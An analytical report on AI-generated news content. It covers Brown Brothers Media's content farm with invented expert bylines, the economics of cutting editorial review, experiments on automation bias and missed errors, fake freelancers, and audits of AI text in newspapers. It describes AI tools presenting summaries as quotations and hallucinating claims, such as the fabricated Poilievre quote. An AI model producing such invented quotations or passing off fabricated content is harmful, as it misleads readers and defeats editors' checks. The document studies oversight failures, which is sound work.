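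Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, report that Brown Brothers Media bought established specialist websites and filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by their count. Former insiders told them that the company had fired a large proportion of its writers in 2024. Its websites credited articles to experts who did not exist, and some material was plagiarised or made up. Earlier, the company had paid gig workers in Vietnam, the Philippines and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to write cheap articles, according to AV Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"*.

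In a May 2025 press release, Brown Brothers Media claimed more than 50 million page views a month and gave much of the credit to Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles. AV Club reports that this is more than NPR gets and nearly as many as The Washington Post. Outsiders can't easily verify the company's figure.

If the claim is roughly right, Brown Brothers Media could probably have afforded some review. Suppose it published 5,000 articles a month and earned $10 for every thousand page views:

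50,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $10 = $500,000

That averages $100 an article, so a $10 review would have taken a tenth of the revenue. Most articles would have earned far less, because page views are very uneven, but the company could have limited review to those that began to attract readers. Review would have added little to its income, because Google was already sending readers to the unchecked articles.

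The company's co-founder, Justin Brown, gives a different account in *Expanding Our Network*, where he wrote that the company invested in editorial quality and that "we do not buy sites to strip them for parts". He put the team at more than 25 people, including designers and developers. Maggie Ortlieb, who founded VegOut, one of the company's websites, and sold it after about ten years, said the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website".

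Buying established websites also gave the company reputations that other people had earned. Google and readers had learned to trust VegOut and Space Daily when people wrote and edited them. That trust takes time to fade, and until it does, a new owner can cut review and keep most of the traffic.

A similar case had come to light in February. Waugh (2026), in *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers*, reported that Clickout Media, an agency that specialises in search rankings, had taken over three gaming websites, The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider. Up to 20 staff were believed to have lost their jobs. Videogamer's journalists said that AI-written casino stories appeared late in 2025, before the firings. The replacement writers had false names, pictures and biographies.

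Brown Brothers Media eventually faced a severe penalty. While Harrison Dupré and Christian were still reporting, Google gave them only a generic comment and seemed to take no lasting action. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media stopped publishing after their exposé, at least for the time being. About two weeks after the exposé, its websites had vanished from Google News and were very hard to find through Google Search, according to Madata.GR's Greek report, *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026).

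In the model, L had been close to zero for each error and then became most of the business at once. A publisher that expects this can check its articles or make exposure less likely. Brown Brothers Media deleted a great deal of content once reporters began asking questions. If Google had acted on complaints about individual articles, Brown Brothers would have had a reason to check them.

### What does falling search traffic do to the sums?

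Google search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Chartbeat figures cited in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The decline was twice as steep as in the previous year. If referrals fell by about 20% in the first year and 40% in the second, publishers kept about 48% of their Google search traffic over the two years (0.8 × 0.6).

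Small publishers have probably suffered most. Chartbeat data in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) show that search traffic fell over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. Large companies have been affected too. Ziff Davis, which bought CNET from Red Ventures in 2024, lost 37% of its Google referrals (Rijo, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*, 2026). USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, cut $100 million in costs.

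Total visits have held up better than search referrals. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that visits to top American news sites fell 30%, from a peak of about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The peak came in the month of a presidential election, so the 30% figure overstates the underlying decline.

To see how this affects review, add the revenue from each article to the invented example. Suppose an article earns $20, all of it from search visitors. With review, the publisher pays $10 for the check and loses a further $4 on average to the errors that reviewers miss. Without review, it loses $10 on average to errors. A 40% fall in traffic cuts the revenue to $12:

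| Revenue per article | Profit with review | Profit without review |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $6 | $10 |
| $12 | −$2 | $2 |

Dropping review saves $4 an article in both rows. In the first row, a publisher could keep its reviewers and still make a profit. In the second, it has to drop review, stop publishing the articles, or lose money on each one.

Falling search traffic could also give publishers a reason to keep checks. Abu-Fadel notes that many are putting more effort into newsletters, events and other direct relationships with readers, and Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* that direct visits have grown. A subscriber who finds an invented quotation can cancel, so L is higher for a publisher that depends on subscribers. Search traffic will probably keep falling. In a survey of 280 media leaders, respondents expected a further drop of 43%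 within three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Publishers that still depend on search traffic will be under the most pressure to cut checks.

### When is cutting review the right decision?

The best argument for cutting review is that publishers can then afford coverage that would otherwise not exist. In the second row of the table, if review is required, the publisher drops the article and readers get nothing. Without review, readers bear $800 of the harm from each error, which averages $40 an article at a 5% error rate. An audience of 4,000 benefits overall if the article is worth more than a cent to each reader. At a 1% error rate, that threshold falls to a fifth of a cent.

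AP's automated earnings stories fit this argument well because most were about companies AP had not previously covered, and AP ended review only after a trial. However, there is still no reliable error rate for these stories.

Nanopress, which produces morning newsletters for more than 70 communities and neighbourhoods in the Boston area, also has a reasonable case for cutting review. It gathers its information from local government, civic groups and news organisations. Kennedy (2026), a journalism blogger who is generally worried about AI news sites, considers it the most well-intentioned of the recent projects. At 15 minutes each, checking 70 newsletters would take 17.5 hours of work every morning. Finishing in two hours would require nine editors, which a small local service probably can't afford. A cheaper option would be to check only the details that people act on, such as the time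 and place of a public meeting. Nanopress also depends on local reporters for some of what it summarises, so it can add to their coverage but can't replace it.

Brown Brothers Media can't make the same case. The websites it bought already covered their subjects, and the company's many slight variations on the same story crowded real journalism out of Google News. Articles like these may leave readers worse off even when they contain no errors, because they make better ones harder to find.

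Speed is a good reason to skip review when the review causes the delay and readers can use the minutes saved. Readers can use those minutes if the story is an alert about a nearby earthquake, but not if it is an obituary. Even for earthquakes, a hurried check can let false alarms through, as happened at the Los Angeles Times. Publishers also have reason to hurry because the first article on a subject can attract the most search traffic, even if readers gain nothing from seeing it ten minutes sooner.

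Whether automation frees staff for reporting depends on what the employer does with the time saved. AP said it kept its staff and gave them more time for reporting, while Microsoft and Brown Brothers Media made cuts. Those cuts may also have produced real savings, but readers of MSN and VegOut got no extra reporting from them.

Keeping the staff also makes the decision to cut review easier to reverse. If AP had found problems in a sample of its earnings stories, its business reporters could have started reading them again the next day, whereas Microsoft would first have had to hire reviewers.

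## How well do people catch errors in machine-written material?

The reviewers at the invented publisher caught 60% of serious errors. Real reviewers can do better, or much worse. In an experiment at a major machine-learning conference, only one of 79 human peer reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). This is probably close to the worst case, because peer reviewers have a lot to judge besides correctness and little reason to suspect a planted mistake. Still, experts evidently miss errors even when AI isn't involved, so a poor result on AI text should be compared with results on human-written text before anyone blames the AI.

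The most useful recent experiments tested doctors and paid online workers, who are imperfect stand-ins for editors. But the researchers planted the errors themselves, so they knew how many there were to find. Nobody knows how many errors there were in CNET's explainers or the Express Desk's stories.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission means following the software's wrong advice, as the Los Angeles Times's editor apparently did with the false earthquake alerts. An error of omission means missing a problem because the software did not flag it, which may be how copied phrases got past CNET's editors and their plagiarism checker.

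*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, explained over-reliance by the way people divide their attention. They argued that people with several jobs to do give less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling well. That is usually sensible, since an editor with 40 stories to approve can't treat them all as equally suspect.

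*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

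The drop in accuracy overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because the higher figures include cases where a correct suggestion helped. A group reading the same mammograms unaided would probably have scored in between. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers misread more than half of the cases, even though they were working in their own field and could see the image.

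Pathologists did much better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer on whether the figure was above 25% only 67 times, 29 times for the better and 38 (about 7% of assessments) for the worse. This isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' figures, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right. The pathologists also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, a step that reduced over-reliance in earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse.

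### Rare errors and wandering minds

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and know it best from image searches. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the researchers cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

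Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed a similar experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. One group worked through 12 blocks of 80 images in which 10% of the cells were cancerous. Although they knew this proportion in advance, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

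Taking a majority vote made this worse. If three people each miss 51.1% of the cancerous cells, independently of one another, the majority misses about 52%. If each missed only 30%, the majority would miss about 22%. Voting amplifies whatever the typical person does, so it helps only if that person usually catches the error. A newsroom could avoid the problem by acting on any single objection. Two reviewers who each miss 51.1% of errors would then both miss an error only 26% of the time (0.511 × 0.511), on the optimistic assumption that they don't tend to miss the same ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced slower answers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms.

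Professionals are not immune. The same paper cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners.

Loss of attention seems to be a large part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and measured how often their minds wandered. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare targets. Older research on vigilance, meaning attention during long monitoring, supports this explanation, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that observers in those experiments watched for brief signals, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An article also stays on the screen, so an editor whose mind wanders can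 reread a paragraph, but only after noticing the lapse.

How far this carries over to text is uncertain. Errors in text are probably harder to find than weapons in a suitcase, because a wrong number looks just like a right one. But an editor can check a list of claims one at a time, which forces a decision about each.

### Does a better AI make its users less careful?

If people relax when errors are rare, improving the software could make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each read 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from data on people who had taken an official maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

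Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the results come from the remaining 32. The figures below adjust for differences between recruiters.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
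| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

The evidence for Dell'Acqua's conclusion that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The gap between 75% and 74% could easily be chance. A second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence, showed a larger gap of borderline statistical significance. The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so the difference came from people slowing down when they had been told that their AI made more mistakes.

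The recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were right 74% of the time. They would have been right about 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation, so they must have overruled a lot of good advice. Medical trials have also found that adding a person does not guarantee an improvement. In a randomised trial cited by *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors using GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than doctors without it, but they did not automatically beat GPT-4 working alone. Reviewers can introduce errors, and a publisher will miss these if it measures only the errors they catch.

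### What happened when people checked AI text?

The study by Biro and colleagues (2025) came closest to replicating an editor's job. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physicians could edit before "sending" it, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors.

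Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, a detection rate of 25% to 35%. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians thought the drafts were safe.

Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word. Since they left errors in roughly 70% of the faulty drafts, they must have edited about 30% and still missed the mistake. Small edits in a draft's history are therefore poor evidence that anyone checked the facts. The experiment was also easier than real work in one respect, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty.

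Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

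The physicians offered sound advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered some flawed advice. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, physicians got about 62% of those cases right, though some of the correct diagnoses came from physicians who never looked at the recommendation. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

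Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, show most clearly which errors people catch. They paid 2,784 people online to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", the table it supposedly came from, and the rules for choosing the right number. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand, imitating mistakes language models had made on the same task.

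Participants caught 82% of simple slips such as confused digits, about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules. The conditions were favourable, because the source was on the same screen, each screen had a single claim to check, and more than half of the figures that counted towards the results were wrong.

Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. Some of this speedup surely came from practice, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters also sped up without becoming less accurate. Participants spent almost exactly as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so a supervisor could not have used the time to tell which errors they had noticed. People who were slower over the whole task missed fewer errors, but they also rejected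 more correct figures.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference to accuracy, though it was only 75 pence and a larger one might work better. Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus, as people who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it, but raised more false alarms. When people had to supply the correct value to reject a figure, they rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones. This is a problem for newsrooms, where editors usually have to fix the mistakes they find.

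Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found something similar in three experiments with reasoning puzzles, which had more than 1,300 participants (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave's paper, reports that paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback improved performance, but faulty advice still made them less accurate.

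### Why review looks wasteful as the software improves

A careful reviewer should also check less as errors become rarer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much less. In this model, a reviewer who searches a faulty draft takes five minutes on average to find the error, and the chance of still not having found it shrinks exponentially with time. Fixing an error takes ten minutes. Publishing it costs someone 600. Checking then pays only if the share of faulty drafts is above:

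5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85%

Above that threshold, the best time to spend on each draft is:

minutes = 5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With these numbers, improving the software has the following effects:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Faulty drafts published per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
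| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |

The last column doesn't change. The reviewer turns all of the improvement into saved time, so readers see as many errors as before, even though nobody in the model is lazy or biased. The exact result depends on Lijo's simplifying assumptions, such as the shape of the search curve, but it is natural for reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors as searching yields less.

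Reviewers miss many more errors when they trust the drafts too much. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 1% do. The reviewer is then predicted to spend 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3, and to let through about 85 faulty drafts per 1,000 instead of 8.5. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, using briefs that each contained nine figures. When told that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, the AI checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The test covered only software, but the doctors who thought faulty drafts were safe may have been making the same mistake.

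The errors that remain as software improves may also be harder to see. Of 100 errors like those in Beck's experiment, 50 would be slips, 30 misplaced figures and 20 misunderstandings of the rules, and reviewers would catch 70 at Beck's rates. If better software removed nine-tenths of the slips and misplaced figures but only half of the misunderstandings, 5, 3 and 10 would remain. Reviewers working just as hard would catch between nine and ten of those 18, or 53%.

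The low-prevalence effect adds to this problem. If Wolfe's figures held for articles, an editor who read 1,000 of them at an error rate of 1% would find seven errors and miss three. At five minutes an article, that is about 12 hours of work per error found, and a manager could reasonably ask whether it is worth it. But the manager sees only the seven errors found, and can't tell whether there were ten in total or, if the editor catches errors at the physicians' lowest rate, 28. If there were 28, the review should be improved, but the same low count could lead the manager to abolish it.

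Lijo also calculates that, to justify ending the checks, a publisher would need 352 checked drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. If the checkers miss most errors, as the physicians did, even a run like that would be very weak evidence that the error rate is low.

### Can requiring review do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, so requiring them to oversee it does not protect the public. He says the requirement nevertheless creates "a false sense of security" about the algorithm, which lets agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid responsibility for the results.

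In an experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants read pretrial case files and made decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

The second step fits some of the news cases well. CNET answered its critics by pointing to its expert editors, and Ventures Media put "reviewed and edited" on articles that may have had no review at all. However, Green writes about systems that might be unfair or unsuitable no matter how carefully an official reads each decision. An invented quotation is an easier problem, because there is usually a recording, document or person to check it against.

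Some evidence supports the obvious reply to Green, that review can work when the reviewer is properly equipped. In a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's medical AI, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing AMIE usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall, according to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. The 6.5% can't include hallucinations the cardiologists missed, and many of those they found were mild. But they knew the subject and could check AMIE's statements against the test reports. They were also reporting hallucinations to the researchers, which probably made them look harder.

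*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that some experiments make people look worse at catching errors than they are in their own jobs. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four that did not used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Expertise isn't enough by itself, though, since Dratsch's radiologists and Biro's physicians were also experts doing familiar work and still missed errors.

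Easy checking has better support than any other condition for catching errors. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to confirm. Both findings favour Cleveland.com's arrangement, in which reporters check drafts against their own notes, over CNET's.

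A list of what to check probably helps too, especially with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI checkers on medical notes from which the researchers had removed a fact. Most checkers did little better than chance at telling the altered note from the complete one when asked to judge it as a whole. They did much better when they first listed the facts in the original conversation and then looked for each one in the note. People may not respond the same way, but an ESPN editor with a list of the day's main events would have been reminded to look for Alex Morgan's farewell.

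Too little time makes checking impossible, as with Quartz's nine minutes per article, but more time does not help a reviewer who has nothing to compare the text with. These experiments provide even less evidence about reviewers' authority than about time, because the participants nearly always had the final say, unlike the Washington Post's podcast testers.

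## How do the errors come to light, and how many stay hidden?

Unlike researchers who plant errors in a test, a newsroom knows only about the errors that somebody notices and reports. The table shows who did so in nine cases. Some of the times in the table are estimates, because outlets rarely say when they learned of a mistake.

| What went out | Who noticed | How long after publication |
|---|---|---|
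| AP, 2016: a misleading comparison of revenue | The company in the story | Probably the same day |
| CNET, 2022–23: finance explainers with errors | Futurism, a rival site | Up to two months |
| Gannett, 2023: sports reports with unfilled nicknames | Readers on social media | Days or weeks |
| Politico, 2024: faulty live summaries | Its journalists, whose union filed a grievance | Within weeks |
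| Wired, 2025: a feature by an invented freelancer | Wired's staff, after an odd payment request | Within weeks |
| Washington Post, 2025: podcasts with invented quotations | Staff, whose complaints leaked to Semafor | Within 48 hours |
| Mississippi Free Press, 2026: a column by an invented author | Its opinion editor, after an odd invoice | Two or nine days |
| New York Times, 2026: an AI summary printed as a quotation | Not disclosed | At most 17 days |
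| Cleveland.com, 2026: a story under an absent reporter's name | The reporter | Probably days |

An organisation's own checks found the errors first in only one of the nine cases. The Washington Post's testers failed most of the podcast scripts before the release, but the Post went ahead anyway. Staff at Wired and the Mississippi Free Press were also the first to notice errors, but only because of a problem with a payment. The journalists who objected at Politico and Cleveland.com had to do so through a union and on social media, after the text was already public.

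Press Gazette's tracker of AI mistakes, which Tobitt compiles, shows a similar pattern. It had about 25 entries in July 2026, and in about three of them the outlet's own staff noticed the error first. These outlets were Wired, the Mississippi Free Press and The Grind, a Toronto magazine that delayed an issue after its editors grew suspicious of the articles they had commissioned. The true number may be a little higher, because some entries don't make clear who noticed first.

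This is weak evidence about how well internal checks work. If an editor deletes an invented quotation before publication, there is usually no scandal for Press Gazette to list. The tracker suggests only that once an error has got past the editors, an outsider will probably find it before they do. It is also far from complete, with no entry for AP, Gannett, Politico or the Post's podcasts.

### Freelancers who did not exist

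In 2025 at least four publications removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelancer who probably did not exist. Wired's article, about couples who married in online spaces such as Minecraft, quoted several people who do not appear to exist, according to Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. Wired's staff became suspicious when Blanchard could not supply the details the payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a human, according to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*. Wired looked more closely at the details and took the article down in May.

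Other outlets kept their Blanchard articles online until August. According to The Mill, a Manchester news site, Blanchard had pitched Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine Dispatch, an article about a town that turned out not to exist. Furedi alerted Press Gazette, and its investigation, *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025), exposed the rest. Wired published its own account only afterwards. An earlier warning might have let the other outlets remove their articles three months sooner. Business Insider then checked its other first-person essays and removed 38 in total.

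The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, published a column about the gig economy on April 7, 2026. Kevin Edwards, the opinion editor, wrote on the site that nothing about the column had seemed unusual. Then the author sent an invoice with a different name on it. Edwards found that the author's social media links were all dead and that AI had generated the author's photograph. An editor elsewhere had already recognized the same writer as a fake but evidently had no way to warn everyone else. Edwards checked other recent submissions, found more columns by fake authors, and pulled three that were due to run.

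Both outlets caught the problem through the payment process rather than by reviewing the text, and only because the writers wanted money and were careless about how they asked for it. The Mississippi Free Press also takes unpaid columns, and an invented author who wanted only publicity would never have sent an invoice. Publicity does seem to be the motive in some cases. In April 2025, Press Gazette found that companies selling products such as vapes and CBD oil appeared to be supplying journalists with invented experts, apparently to get links from news sites. Publishers removed or amended dozens of stories.

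Checking the reporting itself is more reliable. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local in Toronto, became suspicious of a freelancer, Victoria Goldiee, and contacted people quoted in Goldiee's earlier articles. They said they had never spoken to Goldiee. Four publications then took down articles, one of which had been online since 2024. Any of the four could have made the same calls before publishing, though few outlets could afford to call every source in every freelance article. One call for each new contributor would be a reasonable start.

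The best AI detectors have become much better, although Edwards in substance dismissed detectors as "not very reliable" and Wired's experience supports that view. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that a recent version of the detector Pangram flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people as AI and caught 96.7% of texts written entirely by AI. They also found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, performs nearly as well for about three cents a text, which an editor with a column from a stranger could afford. But a detector can't establish whether the author exists or whether the quotations are real, and a person can invent both without AI.

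### A quotation that sounded right

On April 14, 2026, The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats", which he had not said. The reporter had used an AI tool that presented a summary of Poilievre's views as a quotation, and had not checked it against the speech. The quotation appeared on page A7 and stayed online until May 1, when the Times replaced it with Poilievre's real words, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. In its correction, the Times wrote only that it had "learned" of the error, so it is unclear who found it.

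The false quotation was convincing because it fitted Poilievre's general position, but it changed the substance. In it, he wanted the politicians to resign that night and fight a by-election, whereas in the speech the Times now quotes, he proposed letting constituents petition to remove a member who switches parties.

Searching a transcript for "turncoats" would have exposed the problem in seconds, but nothing in the wording gave editors or readers a reason to search. By contrast, in July 2026 the British local news site Bristol Live left a chatbot's offer to write "alternative headlines" at the end of a Facebook post. Users needed no specialist knowledge to notice it, and they pointed it out in the comments.

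### Why known cases can't give an error rate

Anyone can recognise an absurd error, and people share such errors because they are funny. Readers are unlikely to notice or share a plausible wrong number, so it may stay online permanently. Because of this selection effect, the errors people know about are not typical of all errors.

Suppose a publisher makes 110 errors in a year. Ten are absurd, such as an unfilled nickname, and readers report eight of them. The other 100 are plausible, such as a wrong date, and readers report two. The public knows of ten errors, of which 80% are absurd, although 91% of all the errors were plausible. A publisher that relied on these reports would focus on blocking unfilled nicknames and would barely reduce the total.

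No one can estimate the total number of errors from the ten known ones without knowing what share of errors people notice. Calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many articles outlets produce with AI, a figure they seldom publish.

People who catch plausible errors usually happen to have something to compare them with. The Dutch novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss noticed that the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar had misdescribed the plot of a novel he had written. A reader recognised parts of a Guardian book review in a New York Times review that a freelancer had written with AI. Smaller errors may never reach a reader who can recognise them. Columbia Journalism Review reports that evening roundups made with an AI tool at the Sacramento Bee, a California newspaper, have mixed up the days of the week. A reader who arrives a day late for a meeting because of such an error may well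 assume that they misread the article.

Large outlets also have more readers and more rivals watching them, so a false quotation from a party leader in The New York Times has a fair chance of reaching somebody who knows it is false. The chance is much lower for a false quotation from a school board member in a small weekly, yet small papers use AI more than large ones do.

Checking everything an author has published gives a much better estimate of how many errors there are than waiting for complaints. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive, wrote a blog about journalism and used AI tools to summarise reports. A journalist for the Dutch newspaper NRC checked all 53 posts and found quotations he couldn't verify in 15 of them (28%). Vandermeersch admitted that months earlier he had noticed invented quotations in two articles and had not corrected them. Before NRC's investigation,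 presumably almost no errors were publicly known.

### What audits of newspapers measure

The main audit of AI text in newspapers is still the 2025 study by Russell and colleagues at the University of Maryland. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 9.1% of the articles. It labelled a little over half of those AI-generated and the rest mixed, meaning that some passages looked human and others did not. A mixed label doesn't show whether software corrected the grammar or wrote the article.

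The audit depends on how often Pangram wrongly flags human writing. Pangram's own figure for news is 0.001%. Outside researchers found 0.08%, and their test is especially useful because some of the audit's co-authors work for Pangram. Russell and colleagues tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when almost nobody had access to ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 187 of the audit's 186,507 articles, but it flagged 17,059, so false alarms can't explain the result.

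Missed AI text could matter more. A simple correction for both kinds of mistake is:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of AI text caught − false alarm rate)

If the version of Pangram in the audit caught 96.7% of AI text, as the recent one does, the true share is:

(9.1% − 0.1%) ÷ (96.7% − 0.1%) = 9.3%

If the detector caught only 70% of AI texts, the true share would be 12.9%. A rate that low is possible because the 96.7% figure applies to texts written entirely by AI, and mixed texts are harder to detect. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes an article that Pangram rated as 93% human even though it openly credited passages to ChatGPT.

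The share of articles flagged varies widely by owner. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1% at Hearst's. It also flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, perhaps because local papers use AI to translate. It flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. Most of the people who wrote the flagged opinion pieces were guest contributors, so some editors may not have known they were publishing AI text.

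Only seven of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues sampled disclosed AI use, which suggests a disclosure rate of between 2% and 7% among all flagged articles. Two of the 200 came from newspapers that publicly ban AI-generated content. Either Pangram was wrong about those two or the ban had not worked, and readers can't tell which.

No newer figure for newspapers is directly comparable. The Maryland team added articles up to June 12, 2026 to its website, AI News Audit (2025), and rescored the old ones with a newer version of Pangram, but the announcement did not include a new overall share. Desai and colleagues ran Pangram on 1,000 recent news articles, and it labelled 812 as human. They assembled the articles to test detectors, not to estimate how common AI text is, so the remaining 19% does not show that AI use has doubled.

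Estimates for the wider web, which don't apply to newspapers specifically, are higher. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages and estimated that 24% of those online in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. They measured false alarms on pages from before 2022 and let detectors' error rates vary by language and type of site, which is a more careful correction than the one above. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. The marketing firm Graphite put AI articles at about half of new ones, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The two figures are compatible because Graphite counted only new articles, while Visokay and colleagues covered everything still online, including pages that people wrote years ago.

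The Maryland audit also allows a rough guess at how many errors stay hidden. About 9,800 articles carried the AI-generated label. If 41% of them had a hallucinated claim, as in the sample that Russell and colleagues checked, about 4,000 were faulty. Press Gazette's tracker, which covers several countries and goes back to 2023, had about 25 entries in July 2026. Some entries cover dozens of articles, and newspapers may have quietly corrected many errors. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, most of the errors would still be missing from the public record.

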